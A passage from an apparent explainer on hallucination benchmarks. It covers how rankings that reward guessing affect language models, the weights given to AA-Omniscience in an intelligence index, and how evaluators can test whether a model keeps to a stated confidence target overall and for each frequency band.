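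They also argue that adding specialised hallucination tests is not enough while the main rankings still reward guessing. At least one important ranking has since changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its overall index of model ability, and Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, gives the weights as 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for avoiding hallucination. Under those weights, a model that gets 60 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong gains from answering one more only if its chance of being right is above about 60 percent. This threshold depends on the model's other results, so a model cannot work it out from the question, a problem that a stated target avoids.

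Evaluators can run the same questions with several targets to see whether a model adjusts its behaviour. If it answers only when its chance of being right is above 75 percent, fewer than a quarter of its answers should be wrong. Evaluators should also check this separately for each frequency band. Suppose a model gives 900 answers about popular facts, of which 5 percent are wrong, and 100 about rare facts, of which 60 percent are wrong. Its overall error rate is 10.5 percent, so it would pass a test at t = 0.75 overall but fail on the rare facts.
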